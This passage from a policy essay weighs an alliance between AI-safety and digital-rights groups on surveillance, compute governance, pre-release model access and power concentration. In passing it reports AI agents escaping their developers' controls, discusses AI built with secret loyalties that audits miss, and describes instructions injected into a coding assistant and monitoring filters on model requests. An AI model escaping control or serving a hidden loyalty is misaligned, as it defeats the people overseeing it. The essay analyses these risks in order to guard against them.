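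The letters had little visible effect on the votes either. The House had passed the data broker bill in April 2024, almost two years before the letter with 133 signers. Six weeks after that letter, the House voted to renew Section 702 for three years without closing the loophole. Congress then let the law lapse, but the dispute over Bill Pulte, the acting intelligence director, explains the lapse much better than the letters do. The letters may have influenced some members in private, and a signature from an unfamiliar group could matter most to a member who already distrusts the ACLU.

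The two camps have at least begun to use each other's arguments. In September 2026, the ACLU (2026) opposed a provision in a cryptocurrency bill that would let companies seek waivers from financial rules, including privacy and civil rights protections, for AI experiments. Its senior policy counsel on AI, Jina John, objected that Congress was considering this while AI leaders were "warning of catastrophic risks". She used those warnings to defend existing rights but did not ask for the controls on advanced AI that many AI-safety groups want.

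Lobbying records would be better evidence of a working alliance than more signatures. American organisations that employ lobbyists generally have to report every quarter which issues and bills they lobbied on. If the Future of Life Institute or Encode lobbied Congress on Section 702 after signing in March, its reports should list that work.

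## Do AI-safety proposals undercut the alliance?

In the letters they both signed, the two camps ask the government to collect less information about people, but much of the AI-safety agenda would have governments collect more information about AI, including who is training the most powerful models, where the chips are, and what unreleased models can do. Some of these proposals would affect only a few large companies. Others would have officials watch researchers and computer owners, or would put the most powerful AI under a single government's control, where a would-be autocrat could take it over.

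### Six proposals

Most of the proposals rely on compute governance, which means regulating AI through the chips and data centres used to train and run it. Anyone can copy code, but advanced chips are expensive and very few companies make them, so governments can track the chips.

| Proposal | Under scrutiny | Information collected | Who holds it | Likeliest abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting of large training runs | A small number of AI companies | Size of the run, security measures, test results | A regulator | Punishing a company that criticises the government |
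| Customer checks by cloud providers | People and firms that rent computing power | Names, addresses, payment details | The provider, and the government on request | Finding out who runs a dissident website |
| Chip location verification | Owners of advanced chips | Rough location of each chip | The chip maker or export regulator | Adding a remote off-switch |
| Government access before release | AI companies | The model and its test results | Security agencies | Blocking a company the president dislikes |
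| Treaty limiting AI development | Data-centre owners, possibly researchers | Chip registers, inspection reports, intelligence | A treaty body and national governments | Spying on scientists |
| Single state-led project | The project's staff | Almost everything about advanced AI | The executive branch | A power grab |

The United States briefly had a version of the first proposal. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report any training run of more than 10²⁶ calculations, along with the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. The Nvidia H100, a chip many AI companies were using at the time, can do about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, so reaching the threshold would take about 70 million chip-hours and cost roughly $140 million at $2 an hour. Somebody with a single chip would need almost 8,000 years,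 so officials could hardly use such a rule to monitor the public.

The threshold may not stay that high, though, because developers keep finding ways to build models with the same abilities using less computing. If the computing needed halved every year, the $140 million run would cost about $140,000 after ten years. A regulator that still wanted to cover models with those abilities would have to lower the threshold and start monitoring universities and small firms.

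Cloud customer checks affect more people from the start. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those who trained powerful models. To find out which customers are foreign, a provider has to ask all of them. Many people rent servers for private or politically sensitive reasons, such as publishing leaked documents. Unless Congress closes the data broker loophole, agencies might be able to buy the identity records through a middleman. A narrower rule could apply only to customers who rent thousands of chips at once.

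Chip location checks can reveal little more than a chip's rough distance from a server. Suppose an exporter says a chip is in Singapore, but a regulator suspects that smugglers have taken it to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away. A trusted server in Singapore sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. If the reply arrives within five milliseconds, the chip must be within 750 kilometres, because the signal has to travel both ways and cannot go faster than light. This rules out Shenzhen without revealing the chip's exact address or what it is computing. Someone could still cheat by extracting the key. A government might also later demand that chip makers add a way to switch the chips off.

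The treaty against superintelligence that ControlAI and others want could need much more intrusive enforcement. Large data centres use so much electricity that inspectors could find them far more easily than face-matching software on ordinary servers. But in November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian AI-safety group, published a draft treaty that would also cover clusters more powerful than 16 H100s, which a university laboratory might own. It would also restrict some AI research. The research restrictions make sense as a way to stop people from building dangerous AI with fewer chips than the treaty covers, but governments would probably have to monitor what individual scientists study and share to enforce them.

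### Bostrom's argument for watching everyone

Nick Bostrom, one of the philosophers who shaped AI safety, makes the starkest argument for surveillance in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He suggests that at some level of technology, civilisation will almost certainly be devastated unless it leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, police can't reliably prevent crimes, countries can't reliably solve shared problems, and people's motives vary so much that a few will want to cause terrible harm.

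Suppose a new technology lets anyone kill a million people, and one person in ten million would use it. That is 800 people in a world of eight billion. If the police stop 99% of them, eight will still succeed. Preventing almost every attack would mean watching almost everybody, because nobody knows in advance who the 800 are. Bostrom imagines a society in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings and alerts officers to anything suspicious.

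He offers the tags as an extreme thought experiment and doesn't recommend them. The Next Web (2019) lists his four general ways to make a vulnerable world safer: restrict technological development, change the range of human motives, establish extremely effective preventive policing, and establish effective global governance. But he does call the protection that comprehensive surveillance and global governance would offer "a considerable reason in favor" of both (quoted in the discussion of *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*). He adds that the strength of this reason depends on how likely the hypothesis is to be true.

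Bostrom's practical advice is much more modest. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he suggests starting with partial solutions in the most dangerous fields, such as stronger oversight of biotechnology. He also warned that building the means for "turnkey totalitarianism" is risky even if nobody intends to use them. Digital-rights groups make the same argument about face databases.

*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe and that technological development needn't continue. The first objection isn't enough if a weapon is destructive enough, because even one willing user in a billion means about eight people worldwide. The second is more useful to an alliance because it suggests controlling the technology instead of the population.

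Compute governance tries to limit monitoring to data centres. As long as dangerous AI takes tens of millions of chip-hours to build, governments can watch those data centres and leave everybody else alone. If such AI became cheap to build, or if someone leaked a dangerous model, demand for surveillance of ordinary people would grow. AI-safety groups can therefore argue that early limits on a few companies would prevent mass surveillance later. But this argument depends on the limits working, and a government could keep them and still introduce mass surveillance.

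### One project or several?

Some AI-safety researchers want the United States and its allies to combine their most advanced AI development in one project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work as well as people can. The aim is to keep companies from racing each other and neglecting safety. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson tentatively conclude that such a project would probably do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power.

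They expect this to happen in several ways. With no competitors, the project would have more resources and face fewer outside experts who could expose wrongdoing, so its leaders would find it easier to build a secret loyalty into its AI. It would also have less reason to sell its best AI to the rest of the world, which could leave everyone else much weaker. It would probably work very closely with the government, too. A president can't supervise ten companies as closely as one project, so separate companies would stay somewhat independent.

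The benefits of a single project are uncertain. It would reduce racing between Western companies, but China might respond by speeding up. It would have fewer systems to defend and more money for security, but it would also be a more tempting target for spies. Forethought thinks centralisation would probably make it harder for most thieves to steal a model, though perhaps not for China, which would have the resources and a stronger motive to try.

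Supporters could design the project with safeguards. For example, private companies might adapt its models and compete to sell them, and the law could forbid the project from funding political campaigns. But a company shares its AI partly to avoid losing customers, whereas a single project would share only because its rules required it. Forethought asks what would stop the project from ignoring those rules once it had enormous power.

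The question becomes more urgent if AI starts improving itself very quickly. In that case, according to Forethought's *AGI and World Government*, the first project to build AGI could determine what happens next for the world, and could choose whether to share its power. In a later interview published by Forethought, Hadshar and Fin Moorhouse considered an international version of such a project, modelled on Intelsat, the organisation countries set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites. Dividing votes among several governments would make it harder for one president to take control, as long as the other governments could stop the project.

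Even if several companies compete, one of them could have a power-hungry chief executive. Forethought doesn't claim that leaving AI development divided is safe, but it says that anyone very confident that centralising would be good "shouldn't be".

### When the government sees a model first

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order that lets AI companies show the government their most powerful models before release. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) were to develop a test of how well models can hack. Companies whose models passed a threshold could then give the government access to them for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The order said taking part was voluntary and that it didn't authorise a licensing requirement.

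Officials keep the test and the threshold secret, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The NSA administers the test, which Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls a significant choice because it puts an intelligence agency in charge of evaluating commercial AI. In August, Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that the White House would show the finished framework only to selected companies and would not publish it. Access to a model doesn't in itself reveal what its users type, but outsiders can't check whether the government is allowed to keep a copy, or to use the model for its own hacking before anyone fixes the flaws the model finds.

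The voluntary system soon began to look compulsory. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to stop foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and Anthropic shut them down for everyone until 1 July. To keep serving Americans, Anthropic would have had to check users' nationality, so even an order to one company could have led to identity checks on the public. Two weeks after the order, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request.

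EFF had already objected in June, arguing in *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory* (Noble and McSherry, 2026) that the government was singling out Anthropic while leaving models with similar hacking abilities to a voluntary programme. It also compared the export controls to the encryption restrictions it fought in the 1990s, when it helped establish that the First Amendment protects computer code. In its view, restricting access to the best AI threatens people's rights without making them safer, and keeps defenders from finding software flaws before attackers do.

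EFF probably underestimated the danger when it called finding and exploiting flaws "hardly a new feat" for a language model. Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, while models a year earlier were finding fewer than 100. But EFF's complaint about unequal treatment doesn't depend on Mythos being harmless. EFF also accepted that the risks might eventually justify limited regulation if the rules were rational and evenhanded, so it has more room to agree with AI-safety groups than its opposition to release permits suggests.

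Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, developed the argument about power in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argued that the export controls served as a threat to every other AI company, so none could safely treat the programme as voluntary. Under secret rules, he wrote, the government could name the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner" before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee. It could also delay one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested.

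Those are hypothetical abuses, and OpenAI may have had its own reasons to cooperate. In an October analysis for Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) pointed out that the public still didn't know which models the framework covered, who had seen it, or whether companies could share models with foreign governments. That secrecy would make the abuses he imagined very hard to detect. The concern extends beyond the left. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also describes the programme as an involuntary approval system.

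According to Just Security, a formal permit system would need a law, and courts would quickly block one without a legal basis. The administration avoided that problem by using export controls, which Congress had already authorised for other purposes. Many of its critics still want the government to have some power to stop releases. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, complained that the order wasn't mandatory. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result the "worst version" of licensing but agreed with Anthropic that the government should be able to block unsafe models.

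The two camps could agree on procedure without settling whether permits are a good idea. Conner wants Congress to let the president restrict a model only temporarily, with public disclosure and a right to go to court. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections even though courts haven't decided whether a model counts as speech. The Supreme Court required such protections for film censorship in 1965. To ban a film, the censor had to act quickly, go to court and prove that the film was unlawful. A similar rule for AI would let a company release its model if the government didn't persuade a judge in time.

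### Is AI critical infrastructure?

On 20 August 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published two documents whose aims could conflict. In one, ARI argued for a warrant rule under Section 702. In the other, *The Invisible Backbone* (2026), it urged the president to designate AI as critical infrastructure, a status that dams, nuclear plants and hospitals already have.

The designation applies to systems so important that losing them would seriously damage the country's security, economy or public health. ARI argues that AI now qualifies because the military, banks and power companies depend on it. Many of them use products built on the same few models, so one attack could affect them all. In 2025 an attacker inserted malicious instructions into an Amazon coding assistant with 964,000 installs, and only a mistake in the instructions kept them from working. In March 2026 Iran attacked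 Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates.

Companies can protect their own buildings and software, but ARI doubts that any of them can defend the whole sector against a foreign government. In 2024 the Biden administration declined to designate space systems and the bioeconomy as critical infrastructure sectors, partly because other agencies or sectors already covered their risks. ARI replies that AI has no equivalent regulator and faces unusual threats, such as model theft or corrupted training data. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) also argues that without a designation, no agency is responsible for leading the response to an attack on data centres.

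Under ARI's plan, one agency would coordinate the AI sector's defence, and companies would have to report serious cyberattacks. CyberScoop reported that ARI wants that agency to be CISA. A task force would audit data centres' buildings, computer systems and personnel security. Intelligence agencies would assess threats to the sector and share their findings with companies where the law allows.

The last of these recommendations is the most relevant to the accusation in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* (Boguslaw, 2026), an article in The American Prospect. Boguslaw reported in November that AI industry groups were pushing for a designation that would make it easier for companies and federal police to share information about Americans. Unnamed sources told him that the designation would mainly increase surveillance of people who criticise AI. He used ARI's report as an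 example, although ARI campaigns for regulation of the industry.

ARI doesn't propose watching critics or protesters. Its examples of attackers are mostly foreign governments, and incident reports would describe attacks on computers. Anonymous sources are weak evidence of a designation's main effect, and weaker evidence of ARI's intentions. The danger is that officials, not ARI, would decide who counts as a threat.

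Some US authorities already monitor critics of AI. The Intercept's *Cops Are Spying on People Who Criticize AI Data Centers Online* revealed that an intelligence centre in Philadelphia searched AI critics' online comments and warned of violence by "domestic violent extremists". According to AlterNet, WIRED obtained more than 1,000 pages of federal and local reports showing wider surveillance of anti-technology activists. In September the Justice Department warned that anyone who furthers a foreign power's goals, even at a demonstration, must notify the government. Klippenstein's *Feds Target AI Critics As “Foreign Agents”* (2026) interpreted this as a threat to AI's opponents, because President Trump had just blamed China for their movement. That interpretation is plausible but unproven, since the warning didn't name specific protests.

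Companies are collecting information as well. In August *Private Intelligence Firms Are Selling Dossiers on AI and Data Center Critics* (Boguslaw, 2026) reported on private monitoring of the industry's opponents. In September *Anthropic Is Building a Predictive Surveillance System to Monitor Activists* (Boguslaw, 2026) made a similar allegation about Anthropic, which had refused to help the Pentagon with mass surveillance. The evidence was the company's recent hires and comments in interviews. An AI company may face real threats of violence, so hiring people to assess threats doesn't show that it is spying on peaceful critics.

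This surveillance began without a critical-infrastructure designation, so refusing one wouldn't stop it, but granting one could give police and companies another official reason to share information. If an alert like Philadelphia's were included in an assessment of threats to AI, a data-centre company could receive the names of residents who had written angry comments about its building plans. Personnel-security audits could also make employees more afraid to report wrongdoing.

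ARI could meet much of the criticism by asking for limits in the designation itself. These could allow companies and agencies to share malicious code, software flaws and methods of attack, but not reports about lawful speech or protest. An exception for specific threats of violence would let police warn a data centre about a bomb plot. A 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats required companies to remove personal information they knew was irrelevant to a threat. EFF opposed that law because it thought the privacy protections were too weak, so it would probably want an outside body to check what agencies and companies shared.

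### What digital-rights groups could accept

Without rules for AI companies, a few people would also have a great deal of unchecked power, including executives who could keep the strongest models for themselves. After several AI agents escaped their developers' controls, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research group, said that companies' voluntary reports had "proven insufficient". Arnold called for mandatory incident reports and more information about how companies use AI internally.

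Such reports are compatible with opposition to mass surveillance, because they concern what a few powerful companies do with their own systems. So are reports of very large training runs and rough location checks on data-centre chips, provided the checks can't reveal what a chip is computing. Forethought wants legislatures as well as governments to have the technical staff to oversee AI projects. If companies also sent their reports to Congress, and published what they safely could, a president would find it harder to hide misconduct by a favoured company or make false claims of misconduct against its rival.

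Cloud checks need stricter limits because they involve private customers. A high rental threshold would exclude nearly all of them, and agencies should need a court order to see the records of the rest. Early government access to models could be acceptable with published rules and quick review by a judge, but the current American framework has secret rules and no clear way to appeal. A critical-infrastructure designation needs a ban on sharing information about lawful speech. A treaty covering only huge data centres could also be acceptable, because inspectors would check buildings and electricity use rather than people.

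A treaty that required governments to monitor individual researchers would conflict with digital-rights groups' principles, as would any version of Bostrom's freedom tags. A single project under the president would be incompatible with AI-safety groups' own warnings about power grabs unless somebody outside the executive branch could stop it. A president who wanted control of the project could easily exploit Forethought's exception for centralisation that reduces other risks.

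## Should AI-safety groups campaign against present-day surveillance?

Even if AI-safety groups dropped every proposal that digital-rights groups dislike, they would still have to decide whether opposing surveillance is a good use of their money and political goodwill. People who study AI-enabled power grabs disagree about this. 80,000 Hours ranks extreme power concentration among the world's most pressing problems, but its profile of the problem, written by Hadshar, doesn't list surveillance law among the remedies. Hadshar also advises most people to keep the risk in mind for now instead of working on it directly, because badly executed plans could backfire.

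Other organizations are more supportive of work against surveillance. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* (2026) lists protection against AI-enabled mass surveillance and work on secret loyalties among twelve areas the funder wanted to support. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* recommends closing the data broker loophole and building a nonpartisan coalition that includes AI-safety advocates, civil liberties groups and national security think tanks.

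### What a surveillance law could block

Longview warns that powerful AI could let a government closely monitor all its political opponents, "from protestors to judges". Judges and officials can hinder a power grab by refusing to go along with it. In South Korea's 2024 constitutional crisis, Forethought notes, several military commanders refused orders, which probably prevented something worse. A president who could search officers' messages and location records might identify those likely to refuse and replace them beforehand. A law that kept agencies from buying or searching those records would make this harder, at least while courts enforced it.

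Another argument for campaigning now is that anyone who waits until the danger is obvious will have to undo entrenched habits and institutions. *Why isn’t anti-fascism a bigger topic at EAG events*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by the owner of a Toronto landscaping firm, compares creeping authoritarianism to climbing into a cloud, where nobody can tell exactly which step took them into the fog. San Francisco's ban on facial recognition supports the case for acting early, since the city acted before its police relied on the technology. The host of the Dwarkesh Podcast similarly wants political norms on government use of AI, like the taboo on nuclear weapons that developed after 1945.

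Forethought points out that Congress has to pass defence and intelligence bills every year, and that scandals can create further chances to legislate. The original FISA followed the Church Committee, a Senate investigation into abuses by intelligence agencies in the 1970s. To use the next scandal, campaigners need a bill ready, and digital-rights groups already have several.

### Votes that AI-safety groups don't have

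AI-safety groups have had trouble turning out supporters. A protest against the AI race in San Francisco in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. The forum post *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* complains that only a little over 1,000 people had committed to a planned march on Washington, and that almost no major AI-safety organisation had done any coalition-building.

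Digital-rights groups, by contrast, have repeatedly helped win votes from both parties. Alex McCoy of Humans First, a political advocacy group, told Transformer that AI safety will never match the industry's money and influence "unless it is allied to constituencies who can lend their power together". He expects the protests that matter to be about issues such as jobs and surveillance. The public's priorities seem to support him. Existential risk came last among concerns about AI in every demographic group in a 2025 poll that Transformer cites, while mass surveillance ranks fairly high.

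Campaigning against surveillance would more likely help AI-safety groups get to know congressional offices that have never dealt with them, including libertarian Republican ones, than win votes for limits on superintelligence. Senators who oppose Section 702 or vote for a warrant rule would have no obligation to support those limits.

AI-safety groups could also learn from digital-rights lawyers, who know how to obtain agency documents and challenge secret programmes in court. Forethought wants somebody to file systematic freedom-of-information requests about how agencies buy and use AI. It suspects that watchdogs and civil liberties groups already do some of this, which is a good reason to ask them before starting a new organisation.

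### Is the field already crowded?

Many people already work on surveillance, while Hadshar knew of only a few dozen working to prevent AI-driven power concentration, and even fewer doing so full time. As of September 2025, she knew of only one public round of grants for the problem, worth $4 million.

Suppose 40 people work on AI-enabled power grabs and 400 on surveillance law. If ten move from the first field to the second, the first loses a quarter of its staff and the second grows by 2.5%. The move makes sense only if those ten people can do something the 400 can't. These numbers are invented, but any realistic ones would probably support the same conclusion.

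A grant, by contrast, can keep an experienced privacy lawyer employed without taking anyone away from AI safety. *Urgent and important democracy*, also on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that civil-society groups are losing funding when they most need it. If so, the digital-rights field could be short of money even if it has plenty of expertise.

The link between present-day surveillance and catastrophe may also be weak. Podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, who opposes mass surveillance, ranks it as only the tenth-scariest thing a government could do with control over AI. An army of loyal robots would be more useful for a coup than a database of phone locations.

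Hadshar adds that a measure can make one group's power grab less likely and another's more likely. She gives the example of government oversight of AI companies, which could restrain executives while helping officials. A law that stopped agencies from buying location data might do the reverse on a small scale, because it would restrain officials but leave the data with brokers and technology companies.

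### The cost of opposing a government

AI-safety groups need officials to listen to them, and officials might stop listening to groups that campaign against what they are doing. In September 2025, *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, by the policy writer Anton Leicht, reported that senior members of the Trump administration were watching how money from AI-safety funders reached advocacy groups, and that they readily dismissed advice they could trace to the field's major donors.

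Some organisations seem to have become cautious. According to a commenter on the Toronto post, the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the movement's main conferences, allowed no talks or events about democracy at its 2026 San Francisco conference. The centre cited charity law. American charities may not take part in candidates' campaigns, but they may discuss and advocate policy, so the commenter suspected the centre was afraid of the administration. However, the commenter had also heard from someone there that the policy was probably made in a hurry.

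The Anthropic dispute showed how much an organization can risk by opposing surveillance. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic*, the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that the country should at least have a chance to think about AI-enabled mass surveillance before the Pentagon demanded it. But he cared more about the survival of Anthropic, which he considered the most safety-conscious AI company and likely to do much of the research on making advanced AI safe. He suggested that surveillance wasn't the issue he would have chosen to fight over. An AI-safety group that values its research above its campaigning could reasonably be just as reluctant to risk its own position over surveillance.

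Opponents can also accuse AI-safety groups of hypocrisy. Wiblin (2026), the host of 80,000 Hours' podcast, has called for more government oversight of AI for years, but opposed the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen mocked people in this position for favouring government control of AI until the government tried it. But supporting inspectors who follow published rules is consistent with opposing a minister who punishes a company for refusing a contract. AI-safety groups will find this easier to explain if their own proposals include published rules and a role for courts.

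Surveillance reform is less partisan than most causes, since many members of both parties have voted for a warrant requirement. But while a Republican is president, even a proposal with Republican supporters may look like an attack on him. A group can reduce this problem by campaigning for the same requirement under presidents of both parties, though it will take years to show that its position doesn't depend on who is in office.

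### One message or several?

*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* gives the example of an astronomer who finds an asteroid that may hit the Earth. She goes on television to warn people but spends her spare time posting about zoning reform, and people begin to doubt her warning. The essay distinguishes "load-bearing" politics, such as rules on computing power, which AI safety can't avoid, from "hobby" politics, which makes AI safety less credible to people who don't already agree.

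Surveillance could belong to either category, depending on how likely a power grab is and how much it would rely on surveillance. One reply to *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* argues that the most likely way for AI to kill everyone is through a dictatorship that then turns into something worse. For someone who believes that, limits on state power are close to the centre of AI safety. A group worried only about an AI system escaping a laboratory has much less reason to campaign against surveillance.

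The essay also blames climate activists for confirming Republicans' suspicion that the climate issue was part of a left-wing package. It recommends recruiting champions in both parties to avoid repeating that mistake. A campaign for a warrant rule would help with this more than most campaigns, because the rule already has champions in both parties.

Leicht worries that as a popular movement grows, members who care much more about other complaints against technology companies than about catastrophic risk may take over its agenda. Politicians could then satisfy them with laws that do little for safety. A politician who had helped close the data broker loophole, for example, might consider their work on AI finished.

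He also argues that AI safety makes a poor basis for a movement because its demands have to change with the technology. A demand to pause AI at the level of GPT-4, a model from 2023, would soon have become unworkable. This objection hardly applies to surveillance, where campaigners have asked for much the same warrant rule since 2014. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* raises a related doubt, that striking screenwriters, opponents of data centres and AI-safety researchers have little in common. But groups can support the same bill without agreeing on anything else.

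Digital-rights groups might also object that AI-safety groups would be using them for their credibility. They don't seem to have made this argument publicly, so it is an inference from the distrust between the camps. Others have expressed similar suspicions. A former Biden official told Politico that effective altruists have a terrible reputation on the left in Washington, where people "think EAs are the devil". Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, observed that outsiders find it hard to trust the field's stated motives when its actions often have the same results as deliberate power-seeking.

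Suppose an AI-safety group and the ACLU sign a joint privacy letter in March, and in June the AI-safety group cites it to reassure Congress about a plan for identity checks on cloud customers. The group would then be using the ACLU's signature to support a proposal the ACLU might oppose. The groups could avoid this by agreeing beforehand not to cite a joint letter in support of anything else.

### An illustrative calculation

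Suppose a funder has $2 million, the top of Longview's typical range for a year's grant, and must choose between a campaign for surveillance law and audits for secret loyalties. The percentages below are invented to illustrate the choice. The first row gives the share of power-grab risk that would disappear if mass surveillance became impossible, and the share that would disappear if secret loyalties did.

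| | Surveillance campaign | Secret-loyalty audits |
|---|---|---|
| Share of power-grab risk affected | 20% | 15% |
| Chance that the $2 million brings about the change | 5% | 10% |
| Chance that the law holds, or that the audits work | 20% | 20% |
| Share of power-grab risk removed | 0.2% | 0.3% |

The campaign's assumed chance of success is low because experienced groups have been trying to pass a warrant rule for years, and another $2 million might make little difference. The audits' chance is higher because so few people have tried them. On these figures, the audits remove 50% more risk than the campaign. If the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States is 10%, as Davidson guessed in his AXRP interview, the campaign would reduce it by 2 in 10,000 and the audits by 3 in 10,000, but the audits would remove more risk whatever the starting figure.

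The campaign would match the alternative if any one of its three figures were 50% higher. Little evidence supports a higher chance of passing the law, since the joint letters had no visible effect on votes in Congress. A higher chance that the law holds is easier to justify, because that chance depends on what kind of power grab people expect.

A sudden coup by an automated army would probably make any privacy law irrelevant. Forethought similarly expects privacy technology to be no help against a sudden military takeover, but possibly very important if checks on power erode slowly. Surveillance is also most useful to a leader during slow erosion, because the leader has to spend years identifying and weakening opponents. So most of the 20% in the first row probably comes from slow power grabs.

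Say that four-fifths of it does, and that the law holds in half of the slow cases and 5% of the sudden ones. Its overall chance of holding is then 41%, and the campaign removes about 0.4% of the risk, which beats the audits. But if the law holds in only a quarter of the slow cases, the overall chance falls to 21% and the audits win again. **The answer therefore turns on whether a surveillance law would keep working while a leader slowly dismantled other checks.**

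Legal limits on surveillance have a discouraging record. Barez and colleagues describe a pattern of democracies getting around their own limits. The European Court of Human Rights condemned Britain's bulk interception of communications, for example, but a newer British law authorised bulk collection again. American courts have blocked some of the government's data-sharing projects but let others continue during appeals. A figure of a quarter therefore seems easier to defend than a half, and the lower figure favours the audits.

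That conclusion is fragile, because the audits might not work either. Auditors who see only a model's answers have failed to find even basic secret loyalties. If the audits had a 10% chance of working instead of 20%, they would remove only 0.15% of the risk, less than the campaign in the table.

The calculation also leaves out benefits other than preventing power grabs. A surveillance law would protect people from official abuse even if nobody ever attempted a coup, and an audit might catch an AI system with dangerous goals of its own. It also omits the harm from a government's anger, which would fall mainly on the campaign.

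### Four levels of involvement

A group has options between running a campaign and staying out. The costs below are rough guesses, except for the grants, which use Longview's typical range.

| Involvement | Yearly cost | How easily a group can withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Signing letters | A few days of staff time | Easily, though its signature stays public |
| Lending technical expertise | $50,000 to $300,000 | Easily, when a project ends |
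| Funding existing groups | $100,000 to $2 million | When a grant ends, though the recipient may have to dismiss staff |
| Leading campaigns | Several million dollars | With difficulty, because supporters, staff and opponents now identify the group with the issue |

For most AI-safety groups, lending experts and funding existing organisations look like the best options. Signing a letter is easy, but one more name among 133 adds little unless it belongs to a group that a particular member of Congress trusts.

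Digital-rights groups are more likely to lack technical expertise than any other resource. Barez and colleagues propose logs that attach a cryptographic proof to each decision an AI system makes, so that journalists and campaigners could check whether an agency had followed its rules. Forethought points out that AI systems create records as they work, and that other AI systems could search these records for suspicious behaviour and report it to a court or a congressional committee. Someone has to turn such ideas into legal requirements that agencies can't easily evade.

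The OpenAI researcher who wrote on Windows on Theory pointed out that this kind of monitoring doesn't have to be perfect to prevent mass surveillance, because mass surveillance requires so many requests. Suppose a filter catches only one forbidden request in 1,000. An agency that used a model to profile a million people would set off about 1,000 alerts, while an officer who looked up one ex-partner would almost certainly escape detection. But if officials disguised the requests as routine fraud checks, the same trick might work a million times. The alerts would also need to reach somebody outside the agency.

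Grants can support much more work than a small group's own staff could do, but they come with restrictions. Longview typically funds projects for six to 18 months at first and excludes partisan work. It wants proposals aimed at extreme power concentration, so a general privacy campaign might not qualify, whereas a model law on AI-enabled domestic surveillance would. Research is easier for a cautious funder to support. One project described in the Future of Life Institute's *Mitigate AI-driven power concentration* is developing an index of how AI enables power concentration under different types of government.

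A grant could also hurt the group that receives it. If officials are watching AI-safety money as closely as Leicht says, they could dismiss a long-standing privacy campaign as something AI-safety donors had paid for. The funder should therefore disclose the grant and leave the recipient free to criticise AI-safety proposals. EFF's opposition to release permits, for instance, shouldn't disqualify it from a grant for work on the data broker loophole.

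AI-safety groups should lead a campaign mainly where digital-rights groups are not already running one. Leicht prefers narrow organisations to a broad movement, citing Encode, which combined being a youth group with work on laws against child sexual abuse material. Leicht's *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch* argues for a more varied set of institutions, so that the field as a whole can take more risks and be less vulnerable. A separate organisation could oppose the government on surveillance while others kept talking to officials, but officials would probably not see them as independent if the same donors funded both.

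An AI-safety group could campaign for a law requiring agencies to log how they use AI and to give Congress access to the logs. AI-safety researchers know what the logs should record. Digital-rights groups could use them to find unlawful searches, and AI-safety groups could use them to find systems that obey only the president.
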